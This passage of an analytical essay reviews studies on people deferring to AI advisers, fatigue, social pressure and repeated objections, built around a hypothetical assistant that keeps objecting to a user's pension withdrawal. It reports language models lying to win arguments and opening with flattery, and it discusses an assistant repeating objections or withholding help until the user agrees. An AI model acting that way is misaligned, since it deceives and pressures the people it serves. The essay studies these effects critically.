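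Of the participants who read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3 per cent followed it, compared with 63.9 per cent of those who read that another user of the recruitment website had chosen it. Attributing the rule to ChatGPT rather than a stranger therefore made almost no difference. Other researchers have found similar rates with arbitrary rules in similar tasks, so respect for rules as such, or for the researchers who had put the rule on the screen, may explain most of the compliance.

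Participants who felt closer to the rule-setter, whether human or machine, were more inclined to follow the rule when they expected others to follow it or to disapprove of breaking it. The study did not manipulate closeness, so it cannot show that closeness causes obedience. The association is still a reason to look at how long and how friendly a conversation was before the user gave way.

A rule about coins only requires people to act a certain way. The experiments on advice come closer to testing deference itself, because participants have to say what they think is true.

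### Robots with random opinions

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had participants play the operator of an armed drone. Participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire. The robot had already told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

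The 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their decision to fire or withdraw in 61.9 per cent. When it agreed, they kept their answer 98.8 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. UC Merced wrote in its own summary, *Study* (2024), that about two-thirds of people let a robot change their minds. The paper's percentages are shares of decisions, not of people, and most participants probably both yielded and held firm at some point in the 12 trials.

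The participants were unsure of what they had seen, so by the arithmetic above they had reason to switch if they believed that a robot built to process images was right more often than they were. Their mistake was believing this with no evidence beyond the robot's manner. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent switched more often, which Holbrook and colleagues take as a sign that they trusted its competence and were not just conforming. In UC Merced's summary, Holbrook said that people see AI do extraordinary things in one domain and assume it will do as well in another.

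Participants who switched were no more confident afterwards than before, at about 48 out of 100 both times. Persuasion would usually have made them more confident, so they seem to have adopted the new answer without believing it much, which is a weak kind of deference. A user who says "you're probably right" may be doing the same.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles that people can solve on their own with a little careful thought, which was not possible in the drone task. Each puzzle has an intuitive answer that is wrong. Across three studies with 1,372 participants, people could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give the correct answer on some items and to confidently give the intuitive wrong answer on others.

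In Study 1, participants opened the chat on a little over half of the items. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time. People without a chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong.

The four-in-five figure counts occasions, not people, and many of those occasions would have ended in a wrong answer anyway, since over half of the people working alone got the puzzle wrong. If people who left the chat closed did as well as those who never had one, then those who consulted it on faulty items were right about 19 per cent of the time, and would have been right about 46 per cent of the time without it. By this rough estimate, the wrong advice led to about 27 more wrong answers per 100 occasions, a large effect given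 that anyone could check the advice with a pencil. If the people who asked for help were weaker at puzzles to begin with, both percentages would be lower, but the gap between them would stay the same.

Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Participants who had the chatbot were more confident in their answers overall than those without it, at 77 per cent against 65, although about half of what it told them was wrong. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, and people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

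In Study 3, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether each answer was right. When they consulted the chatbot and its advice was wrong, they rejected it 42.3 per cent of the time, against 20.0 per cent for the other participants. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad and not simply more suspicious. But they still followed wrong advice nearly six times in ten, despite the payment and having seen the chatbot fail. Because the study combined money with feedback, it does not show which of them helped.

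### Whether deference follows the track record

Unlike these studies, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compares a good adviser with a bad one over time, in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 hard two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then GPT-5) and answered again. The model was told to argue for an assigned answer and was allowed to lie. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer always, half of the time, or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often it persuaded them.

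Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the third experiment, some participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line message from "the LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct. The fourth experiment added human advisers, who were other participants.

| Experiment and adviser | Correct answers shown? | Final question | Adviser had always been right | Right half of the time | Always wrong |
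|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation with AI | Yes | One the person was unsure of | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, conversation with AI | No | One the person was unsure of | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation with AI | Yes | The right answer the person was surest of | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation with AI | No | The same | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line AI message | Yes | The same | 25% | – | 6% |
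| 3, one-line AI message | No | The same | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, conversation with AI | Yes | One the person was sure of, rightly or wrongly | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, conversation with a person | Yes | The same | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people's reliance passes the test, because they gave way to a good adviser far more often than to a bad one. Without feedback, it fails. The assistant that had been wrong four times out of four persuaded people on 48 per cent of final questions, and the one that had always been right did so on 38 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants had answered these questions correctly and felt surest about them, so agreeing with the assistant meant giving up a right answer.

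During the first four conversations, participants without feedback resisted wrong claims more than true ones. In the third experiment, the assistant persuaded them 48 per cent of the time when its claim was wrong and 81 per cent of the time when it was true. But noticing that the assistant was wrong on one question did not reduce their trust in it on the last. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

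Trust also started high. In the fourth experiment, participants deferred to the AI in 83 per cent of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any record, and a good record raised this only a little. The record mattered mainly when participants had seen the adviser fail, which lowered their trust. Starting with high trust and lowering it after failures is reasonable with a pharmacist, who has training and a licence. A user has no such grounds for trusting an unknown chatbot unless somebody has tested it on the kind of question she is asking.

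People's stated opinions of an adviser poorly predicted whether they would follow it. Participants in the first experiment who had seen their assistant fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but still took its answer 61 per cent of the time on a question they were unsure of. So a user who says "I don't really trust these things" may still defer to them.

### Deference or persuasion

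In the fourth experiment, people sided with the AI in 83 per cent of conversations and with human advisers in 65 per cent. This gap is not clear evidence of deference to machines, because participants did not know which kind of adviser they had. Almost everyone who talked to the AI guessed correctly, but those who talked to a person guessed no better than chance, and they yielded about as often whether they thought their adviser was a machine or a human. The human advisers were also ordinary participants who often knew no more than the person they were advising. The comparison therefore shows that a fluent model argues better than a stranger with no special knowledge, but not that people would rank it above an expert such as a tax accountant.

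The one-line message in the third experiment is the cleanest measure of deference in the set, because it gave an answer and its source but no reasons. It swayed 17 per cent of people, while a conversation swayed 42 per cent, so most of the assistant's influence came from what it said.

But when the model had to defend a wrong answer, it made false statements in 94 per cent of conversations, and participants mostly had no means of checking them. Someone who changes her mind because of an invented fact is responding to a reason, but she has only the assistant's word that it is true. So a user who can repeat an assistant's argument may still be deferring to the assistant about the facts behind it. If the woman with the pension had given way on tax and explained that the bill would be too high, a judge would need to ask how she knew the size of the bill.

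Models that opened with praise were also more likely to win the disagreement, even after the researchers controlled for how the participant had opened. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success, but a judge can treat praise just before a person agrees as one more reason to doubt the agreement.

These experiments are limited as evidence about a pension decision. Participants had nothing to gain from being right, most of them were students, and the researchers measured their answers straight after the conversation. A physics puzzle also has little to do with anyone's life. But the pension case is worse in one respect, because the woman will not learn for years whether the assistant was right about the bakery, and she may never learn if she stays out. Jones and colleagues give financial advice as an example of a case where feedback comes too late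 for people to learn whom to trust.

A user's own confidence is not a safe substitute for checking. In all four experiments, people who felt more confident were less easily swayed, but 45 per cent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. Rating themselves knowledgeable in a field did not protect participants, though a liking for effortful thought gave modest protection.

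### Whether deference follows the subject

The other half of the mark is the subject of the advice. People's stated attitudes on this look sensible and fit the earlier experiment on estimating dots, where an AI's answers influenced people more than a person's did on a factual question but not on a matter of taste. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions that raise ethical questions, found that people who had a robot adviser often accepted that it had information but questioned its moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No participant with a robot adviser described following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave reasons of their own. These are written comments, though, and the experiments above show that people can follow advisers they say they distrust.

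Records of ordinary use show that a minority of users do defer to AI assistants. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to study 1.5 million consumer conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Among other things, the study looked for "authority projection", in which a user treats the assistant as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive. In a mild case, the user might say "you're the expert on this". In a moderate case, she regularly places the assistant's judgement above her own, with remarks such as "you know better than me". In a severe case, she submits to the assistant outright.

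Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs two of the four researchers, published the rates. Mild cases occurred in about 1 in 175 conversations, moderate cases in about 1 in 8,500 and severe ones in about 1 in 3,900. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 26,000 severe cases daily.

The descriptions suggest why severe cases, oddly, outnumber moderate ones. Many of the severe conversations involved users who called the assistant "Master", some of them in role-play, and the classifier also caught users who made the assistant call *them* master. The severe rate therefore probably overstates sincere submission. The moderate category is closer to what a judge cares about, but it counts only people who put their deference into words. The classifier can't detect someone who silently adopts a verdict, as most people in the experiments did. The figures are therefore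 a lower bound for explicit deference and provide little information about silent deference.

Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions were most common in relationships and lifestyle, where they made up about 8 per cent of the total, compared with under 1 per cent in software development. Users asked whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulating them and whether to leave. The assistant gave verdicts on people it knew only from one side's account, and users rarely pushed back. An assistant has almost no track record of judging strangers' marriages, so if deference should depend on track record, it is least justified here.

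Anthropic stresses that users mostly sought these verdicts and that the assistant gave them without pushing. In the pension case the assistant objected unasked, so the rates do not apply to it. Sharma and colleagues also say that deference, such as a patient's to a doctor, is not harmful in itself but becomes harmful when it leads people to false beliefs or to choices that conflict with their own values.

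Users' ratings don't reliably reveal the problem. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average only when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgement, for instance by sending a message the assistant had written and regretting it. Designers who tune an assistant for immediate approval may therefore reward it for giving verdicts on the matters where users should defer least.

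### Deference in the pension transcript

This sign of deference is a pattern across answers, so a single yes can't show it. But the woman with the pension answered three objections on three subjects, so a judge can compare her answers.

The assistant probably had least to offer on the bakery itself, which she said she knew well, and she held her ground. It may well have been better informed than she was about tax. Tax rules are written down, and a user could reasonably take an assistant's word on them if its answers had proved right before, or if it named the rule so that she could look it up. She held her ground there too, saying that she had allowed for the bill. She gave way on the third objection, about what losing the money would do to her and her brother, although she has known him for decades and the assistant had only an hour's talk about a household budget to go on.

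If she was deferring to the assistant, she did so on the subject where her own *p* was highest and the assistant's *q* was lowest. A person inclined to take the assistant's word would more likely have taken it on tax. Deference is still possible, since the users in the Claude study sought verdicts on the people closest to them.

The third objection also contained no claim that needed expertise. It reminded her of something she could judge for herself, and people can accept a good reason from someone who knows less than they do. If the reminder persuaded her, the assistant's standing had little to do with it.

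The assistant's own wording could change this reading. If it had written that "family investments like this usually end in estrangement", it would have presented itself as an authority on families, and her yes might have rested on a made-up statistic. If it had said that it could not know how her brother would take a loss and asked what she thought, it would have left the judgement to the person best placed to make it. An assistant that states the limits of its knowledge also gives the user a reason to trust it more on some subjects than on others, which she can seldom work out alone.

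So her three answers don't fit deference very well. But the yes came last, after an hour of work and two objections she had already dealt with.

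## Checking for fatigue and the wish to end the conversation

Agreement late in a conversation has more possible causes than early agreement. The woman with the pension may have stopped reading closely by the third objection. She may have read it, disagreed, and found it awkward to refuse again. Or she may have agreed because it was the easiest way to get back to the budget.

A break would help someone who agrees with an assistant because she has stopped reading. It would do little for someone who agrees because she dislikes contradicting others, since she would come back to the same awkward question. People tend to call both fatigue, but only the first is a problem of attention.

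| Mechanism | What has happened | What makes it worse | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn-out attention | She did not take the objection in | Many similar messages, most of them unimportant | Fewer messages, and a different form for the one that matters |
| Discomfort of refusing | She disagrees but does not like to say so | A personal or caring tone | A way to decline without contradicting anyone |
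| Agreement as a price | She disagrees but wants what comes after the yes | Help that waits for her agreement, or objections with no end in sight | Help that continues whatever she answers |

### Worn-out attention

Software developers who use AI agents give many small approvals. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask permission before each command it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how carefully people answer these requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

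Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to argue for letting an automated check take over most approvals, so it had a reason to show that people approve carelessly. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent may have causes other than tiredness. Testers who click without reading get through more requests in the same time, so they may be over-represented among those who reached the fiftieth request. Long sessions may also have involved different work. The post does not say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random time, which would help to settle whether tiredness caused the fall.

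Even if fatigue explains the whole fall, most of the failure has another cause, because five in six testers approved a dangerous command while they were still fresh. They were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would not have hurt them, and some may have assumed the vendor was paying them to approve.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. This alone does not show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Rejecting a plan may be how people ask for changes, so the two rates measure partly different things. Even so, the contrast suggests that users still object when a question is infrequent and concerns something they care about.

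Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about deciding whether to approve an agent's requests, and then surveyed 115. How closely people checked a request depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was and how little time they had. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a run of approvals may reflect fatigue, so a tool should not treat it as a lasting preference. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of those that overstepped its task.

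The pension conversation had three objections, not 50 permission requests, and people do not usually stop reading by the third. Her reply is also slight evidence against inattention. The easiest response to a permission request is to press the key for yes, but the easiest response to an objection in a chat is to ignore it and type the next question about the budget. To write "you're probably right", she had to notice the claim. Inattention becomes a more plausible explanation if the assistant's messages are long, if they all begin the same way, or if the objection is in the fourth paragraph of an answer about something else.

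### Whether willpower runs out

A popular explanation for why people give in late in a conversation is that an hour of effort uses up their ability to resist. Roy Baumeister and three colleagues proposed a scientific version of this idea in 1998 and called it ego depletion. In their best-known experiment, hungry students who had to eat radishes and leave the chocolate alone gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students who could eat the chocolate kept trying for about 19 minutes.

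Many laboratories reported similar effects, and a 2010 meta-analysis of 198 tests put the average at 0.62 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who has just exercised self-control would, about 67 per cent of the time, do worse on the next task than a randomly chosen person who has not.

Larger studies then found almost no effect. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 participants under a single plan, published in advance, and found an effect of 0.04. In 2021, a project with 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants found an effect of 0.06. With effects this small, the person who had exercised self-control would do worse in the same comparison between 51 and 52 per cent of the time, when chance alone would give 50 per cent. A third project, with 12 laboratories, found a reliable effect, but it was only 0.10.

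The tasks in these experiments lasted minutes, so an hour of budgeting could still leave people less alert. But the results do mean that a judge should not assume the woman had less resolve just because the conversation was long. If she was tired, there should be some other sign of it, such as replies that shrank from paragraphs to a few words or a remark that it was past midnight.

People may respond differently late in a sequence for reasons other than fatigue. In 2011, Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli parole boards granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a sitting and almost none just before a break. Many readers concluded that fatigue made judges refuse more requests, but critics pointed out that prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last before the break. Late objections in a conversation can also differ from early ones in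 more than timing, because the assistant may have saved its most personal argument for the end or used up its good ones.

### The discomfort of saying no

A person who isn't tired can still say yes because saying no is unpleasant. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, tried to measure how unpleasant it is. In 2008 they sent fundraisers to 7,668 households in towns around Chicago, on behalf of either a well-liked local children's hospital or a little-known research centre in another state. Some households had no warning, some found a flyer on the doorknob a day earlier giving the hour of the visit, and some found a flyer that also had a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed.

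The flyers separated two motives for giving. People who enjoy giving would be expected to try to be at home, or to send a donation if they couldn't be, while people who give because they find it hard to refuse would be expected to avoid the door.

Without a flyer, 41 per cent of households opened the door. The plain flyer cut that share by about 9 per cent, and the flyer with the box cut it by about 23 per cent. The plain flyer did not change how many households gave. With the box, the number of givers fell by 28 per cent for the hospital (from 7 per cent of households) and by 40 per cent for the research centre (from 5 per cent). Nearly all the lost gifts were of $10 or less. Only one household in the whole experiment gave by post or online.

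The fall in giving is statistically reliable for the two charities together but weak for each alone, and for the hospital it appears only after adjusting for when and where the fundraisers worked. DellaVigna and colleagues also fitted a model to the results, which puts the cost of refusing a fundraiser in person at about $3.80 for the hospital and $1.40 for the research centre. It also implies that half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the visit. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, unlike the finding that small gifts fell when declining became easy and large ones did not.

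Saying "Fine, you're probably right" is more like giving a small gift than a large one, because it takes the woman little effort and gets her past an awkward moment. The assistant could have offered her a way out, like the box on the flyer, by ending its objection with "or we can leave this and go back to the budget". If people still agree when they have that option, their agreement is better evidence that the objection persuaded them.

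### Why observers miss it

Someone who reads a transcript later is likely to underestimate this discomfort. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) wanted to know whether judges can tell when a person has freely agreed to a police search. An undergraduate experimenter in ordinary clothes asked each of 103 students to unlock their phone and hand it over to be taken out of the room, to "check for some things". All but three did so, 56 of them without hesitating. Another 100 students sat in the same laboratory and only imagined the request. Of these, 28 per cent said they would hand over the phone, and 14 per cent thought a reasonable person would.

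The students who actually faced the request also reported feeling less free to refuse than the others expected to feel (3.3 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale). But only two said anything that expressed unease, so in a transcript of the sessions nearly all of them would appear to cooperate willingly.

The same gap appeared outside the laboratory. Los Angeles police records for six months of 2006 show that officers asked 16,228 motorists for permission to search their cars and 16,225 agreed. Online participants, who could earn a bonus for guessing correctly, guessed on average that about 65 per cent had agreed.

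In a second experiment, some students were told that they had the right to refuse to hand over their phones and that refusing would not affect their payment. Most of them understood this, but 83 per cent still handed over their phones, compared with 90 per cent of those who were not told. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons and not because they lack information. Each group had only about 50 people, and a rough calculation shows that the result is consistent with anything from a slight rise in compliance to a fall of about 20 percentage points. Telling people that they may refuse may therefore do some good, but an assistant that adds "of course, it's your decision" to its third objection has not removed the pressure.

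Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, went on to vary the type of search, its consequences and the people taking part. Those who had faced a request reported acting more mindlessly than observers predicted. This makes it harder to separate discomfort from inattention, since a person who says yes to avoid an awkward moment may not think about the request at all.

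### The fear of signalling distrust

Refusing advice can also seem like an accusation against the adviser. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) reports six experiments in which advisers admitted that they stood to gain if people followed their advice. The admission could make people trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to help the adviser.

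The same three researchers later identified a second source of pressure, which they call insinuation anxiety. Once a doctor has mentioned a referral fee, a patient who declines the treatment seems to suggest that the doctor is biased. In a test with real money, an interviewer approached 253 passengers on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. After a short survey, each passenger could take $5 in cash or enter a lottery that paid from $0 to $10, with an average of $4.72. With no advice, 8 per cent chose the lottery. When the interviewer recommended it, 20 per cent did. When he disclosed before recommending it that he would get a small bonus if they chose it, 42 per cent did, although these passengers trusted him less.

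The increase came almost entirely from women, and the same middle-aged man played the interviewer every time, so another interviewer might have had a different effect. Passengers who heard about the bonus reported only slightly more fear of seeming to distrust him, a difference that could be due to chance. They may also have wanted to help him earn the bonus.

In an earlier experiment, 785 people imagined being a patient whose doctor recommended a procedure that would earn the doctor money. Those whose doctor told them about the payment worried more about seeming to distrust him than those who read about it on a sheet from the clinic. They were also more inclined to follow his advice, although they trusted him about as little as the other group did.

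This matters when the assistant's owner has a stake in the answer. For example, a pension company that runs an assistant may earn fees on savings that users don't withdraw. The user should know this, but the ferry result suggests that the assistant should not tell her just before objecting to a withdrawal. A notice on the page, outside the conversation, gives her the same information without making her refusal of the assistant's advice sound like an accusation.

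An assistant with nothing to gain can have a similar effect through its tone. If it writes "I'm only raising this because I care about how things turn out for you", a user who still disagrees has to reject the concern as well as the argument. Nobody has measured whether people fear insulting a program as they fear insulting a doctor.

### Whether the discomfort survives in a typed chat

Most of this evidence comes from face-to-face encounters, and distance weakens the pressure to say yes. Roghanizad and Bohns (2017), in *Ask in person*, had 45 people make requests of 450 strangers, either in person or by email. Asking in person was 34 times as effective, according to Western News (2017). Roghanizad and Bohns attribute this to people's suspicion of emails from strangers and the lack of empathy that results.

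Suspicion of strangers cannot fully explain the pattern, because friends show a similar one. *For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom* (2021) reports a later study by the same two researchers, in which 490 people asked 1,490 friends and others to proofread half a page of text. Asking in person again worked best, and video had no clear advantage over sound alone. The economists who ran the door-to-door experiment also expect less social pressure at a distance. In a 2012 post for Oxford University Press, they conjecture that their result extends to telephone appeals and charity banquets but explains less about appeals by post.

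A typed conversation with an assistant therefore probably carries less of this pressure than a fundraiser at the door. But it carries more than a stranger's email, because the woman started the conversation herself, the replies come at once, and after an hour of help the assistant is no longer a stranger. The direct evidence on whether people feel social pressure from machines is mixed, as the experiments with robots showed. Discomfort alone seems a weak explanation for why she agreed, unless the assistant's third message appealed to her feelings about the assistant.

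### Agreement as the price of getting on

The remaining explanation needs neither tiredness nor embarrassment. A yes given only to get back to the budget can be quite deliberate.

Suppose that each refusal takes a user effort *r*, and that after each refusal the assistant objects again with probability *p*. Holding out then takes her effort *r*/(1 − *p*) on average. Leaving the conversation is a burden of *e*. An insincere yes is a burden of *a*, which includes her unease at giving in and the consequences of having said it. In this simple model, she does best to agree without conviction when *a* is smaller than both *r*/(1 − *p*) and *e*.

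If she thinks there is a 20% chance of another objection after each refusal, the expected burden of holding out is 1.25 times *r*. If she thinks the chance is 90%, it is ten times *r*. In this model, only the objections she still expects matter, not the hour she has already spent. She has refused twice and met a new objection both times, so she has some reason to expect a fourth. The assistant could have changed that expectation by saying that this was the last time it would raise the matter.

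The model also implies that a designer needs to remove only one of the two pressures. If users can leave easily, even endless objections will produce few insincere yeses, because users will leave instead. Difficulty leaving does little harm if the assistant clearly drops a subject once the user has declined.

Users can usually leave a conversation easily by closing the chat window. Leaving becomes much harder if the assistant withholds its help until the user agrees. An assistant that writes "Before I finish the budget, I'd like us to settle the question of the bakery" makes agreement a condition of its help, and a yes to that message is almost no evidence that the user is persuaded. The condition may also be unspoken. If the assistant answers each question about the budget with another remark about risk, the user learns that it will not finish the budget until she gives way.

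A user's circumstances can also make it hard to leave a conversation. She may have an hour of work in it that she cannot save, her employer may require her to use that assistant, or she may be applying for a benefit with a deadline that night. A judge who reads only the transcript will miss most of these circumstances, so it helps to find out what the user would have lost by leaving.

In the pension case, the assistant set no condition for helping with the budget. But it raised one objection after another without returning to the budget, and the user could reasonably have thought that it wouldn't do so until she answered. An insincere yes would also have been very easy to give, because she could still go ahead with her plan.

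### What long interrogations show

Research on false confessions shows that some people will confess to crimes they did not commit to end an interrogation. In 2004, Steven Drizin and Richard Leo published 125 cases of people who had confessed to American police and were later proved innocent. Of the 44 interrogations whose length was known, more than 80 per cent lasted over six hours, and the average was 16.3 hours. Ordinary interrogations in the United States usually take less than two hours.

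These figures do not show that length alone produces confessions. An innocent suspect who keeps denying the crime gives the police a reason to go on, so resistance also lengthens interrogations. But suspects' own accounts support the idea that they confessed to end the interrogation. The five teenagers who falsely confessed in the Central Park jogger case in 1989 had been in custody for 14 to 30 hours, and they later said they had believed they could go home after confessing.

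In 1985, Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman sorted false confessions into types using Kelman's terms. In a compliant false confession, the suspect knows he is innocent but confesses to gain something, such as sleep or a way home. In an internalised one, he comes to believe he may have done it. A long interrogation can produce either, so a judge cannot tell from a conversation's length alone whether the person believes what they said.

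In a 2012 experiment closer in scale to a chat, Stephanie Madon and colleagues asked students whether they had ever committed any of 20 criminal or unethical acts. One answer immediately brought a set of tedious, repetitive questions, and the other raised the chance of having to meet a police officer some weeks later. Students tended to shift their answers to avoid the questions, although this made the meeting, a later but larger nuisance, more likely.

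An assistant cannot detain users or threaten them with prison, and people differ in how readily they yield to questioning, which the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson's suggestibility scale measures. The interrogation cases are therefore weak evidence of how many users will agree just to end the conversation. They do show that people may agree insincerely, even when agreeing has serious consequences, if staying is bad enough and leaving is impossible.

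### Rules that already presume the effect

Some laws let people take back a yes given under this kind of pressure. The US Federal Trade Commission issued its Cooling-Off Rule in 1972, partly because of high-pressure selling. A buyer who agrees to a purchase of $25 or more at home, or $130 or more at a temporary site such as a hotel room or fairground, has until midnight of the third business day to cancel without giving a reason. The seller must tell the buyer about this right and provide a cancellation form. The rule does not cover sales made entirely online, by post or by telephone, where no salesperson is physically present.

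Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission may issue guidelines on how this applies to particular practices. The article lists three, including repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made, especially through pop-ups, and making a service harder to leave than to join.

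An assistant that objects three times to the same plan comes close to the first of these, and one that withholds the budget comes close to the second. The article probably covers neither, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' information to the public, which a private chat does not do. The article also excludes practices that already fall under EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection. The assistant also gave different reasons for its objections, whereas a pop-up that repeats the same question gives none.

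The woman has a cooling-off period even without a law, because nothing she typed in the chat commits her. That would change if the assistant had access to her email and withdrew her request to the pension provider as soon as she wrote "Fine, you're probably right". She may have written this to end the conversation, but it would take effect while she was still in it. A designer can avoid this by having the assistant wait three days before withdrawing the request, and by letting her cancel the withdrawal from outside the chat without giving a reason.

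## Deciding whether to challenge a second time

The woman answered the first objection by saying she knew the bakery well. Instead of going back to the budget, the assistant raised the tax bill and then her brother. A second objection can test whether her choice holds up, but it can also wear her down until she drops a choice she had good grounds for. A designer has to judge beforehand which is more likely, because she might say "Fine, you're probably right" in either case.

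### The case for objecting again

A person may miss or misunderstand an objection. When the assistant mentioned a tax bill, the woman may have thought it meant only the tax she would pay on her pension anyway. In many countries, a single large withdrawal can also push a person into a higher tax band. If she did not know this, she had planned for a smaller bill than she would get, and explaining the point again would help her.

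Her state may also change. *Admission to intensive care*, a paper on shared treatment decisions between doctors and very old patients, recommends that doctors assess more than once whether a critically ill patient can make decisions, because this capacity fluctuates so much. It also suggests relieving pain, improving sleep and addressing poor hearing or sight, to give the patient a fair chance to show her capacity. People planning a budget are seldom that ill, but someone who has been drinking or has had bad news may also reason better the next day.

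A choice that survives several objections has passed a harder test than one that survives a single objection. On Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsiveness to reasons, a person's answer to one objection may reveal little. A woman who can answer objections about the bakery's accounts, tax and her family has shown more than a woman who can answer only the first. This is true only if the objections differ, because holding out against the same objection three times mainly shows patience.

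Research on persuasion gives the case some support. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), adults in the UK discussed political statements with a language model that tried to persuade them. The conversations changed their opinions more than a single written message from an AI did. Participants could stop after two turns without losing their fixed fee, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, so most probably did not badly want to leave. However, they had signed up for a discussion, unlike the woman, who had asked for help with a budget.

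Longer conversations also have a drawback. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a paper on personalised AI advice, notes that an AI in conversation can answer objections and restate its position. Compared with a fixed explanation, this can help people rely on the AI when they should, but can also lead them to rely on the AI when it is wrong.

It is less clear how much the later turns contribute. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) scored five language models as persuaders after each of six turns. The stronger models kept improving, the weaker ones levelled off sooner, and the smaller ones tended to repeat themselves. Another language model gave the scores, so they measure how persuasive a dialogue looked, not whether it changed anyone's mind. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that people's opinion shifts shrank towards zero as their conversations with a language model went on. If most real persuasion happens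 early, a late concession is more likely to have some other cause.

### What people do when told they were wrong

Psychologists have a standard test that includes a repeated challenge with no new information in it. This is Gudjonsson's suggestibility scale, which dates from the 1980s and has four steps:

1. The person hears a short story about a woman who is attacked on holiday in Spain and robbed of her handbag, and then repeats everything she remembers.
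2. She answers 20 questions about the story, 15 of them leading. Ten of these invite her to agree with a false detail, and five offer two alternatives that are both wrong. A question of the second kind might ask whether the thief's car was blue or green when the story had no car in it. The number of leading questions she gives in to is her Yield score.
3. The examiner tells her that she has made a number of errors, that they must go through the questions again, and that she should try to be more accurate. Everyone hears this, however well they did.
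4. She answers the same 20 questions again. The number of answers she changes is her Shift score.

Yield measures how a person responds to a suggestion, and Shift measures how she responds to being told that her answer was not good enough. An assistant that repeats an objection she has already answered implies much the same thing, though more politely than the examiner or Milgram's experimenter with his four prods.

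Hein, Scheuble and colleagues (2021) gave 560 students a typed version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale and compared their average scores with those from earlier studies (*Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*). The table shows some of these averages.

| Version and sample | People | Yield, first round (of 15) | Yield, second round (of 15) | Shift (of 20) |
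|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face, British general population | 157 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Face to face, German students | 101 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Online, German students | 560 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Online, English-speaking students | 41 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Online, Japanese general population (different story) | 442 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 5.3 |

In the British sample that provides the usual norms, people changed about three answers in 20 after the examiner's remark, but on average they accepted only one more false detail than before. Shift counts changes in either direction, so some people were correcting themselves or swapping one wrong answer for another. A changed answer shows that the challenge had an effect, but not whether the new answer is better or worse.

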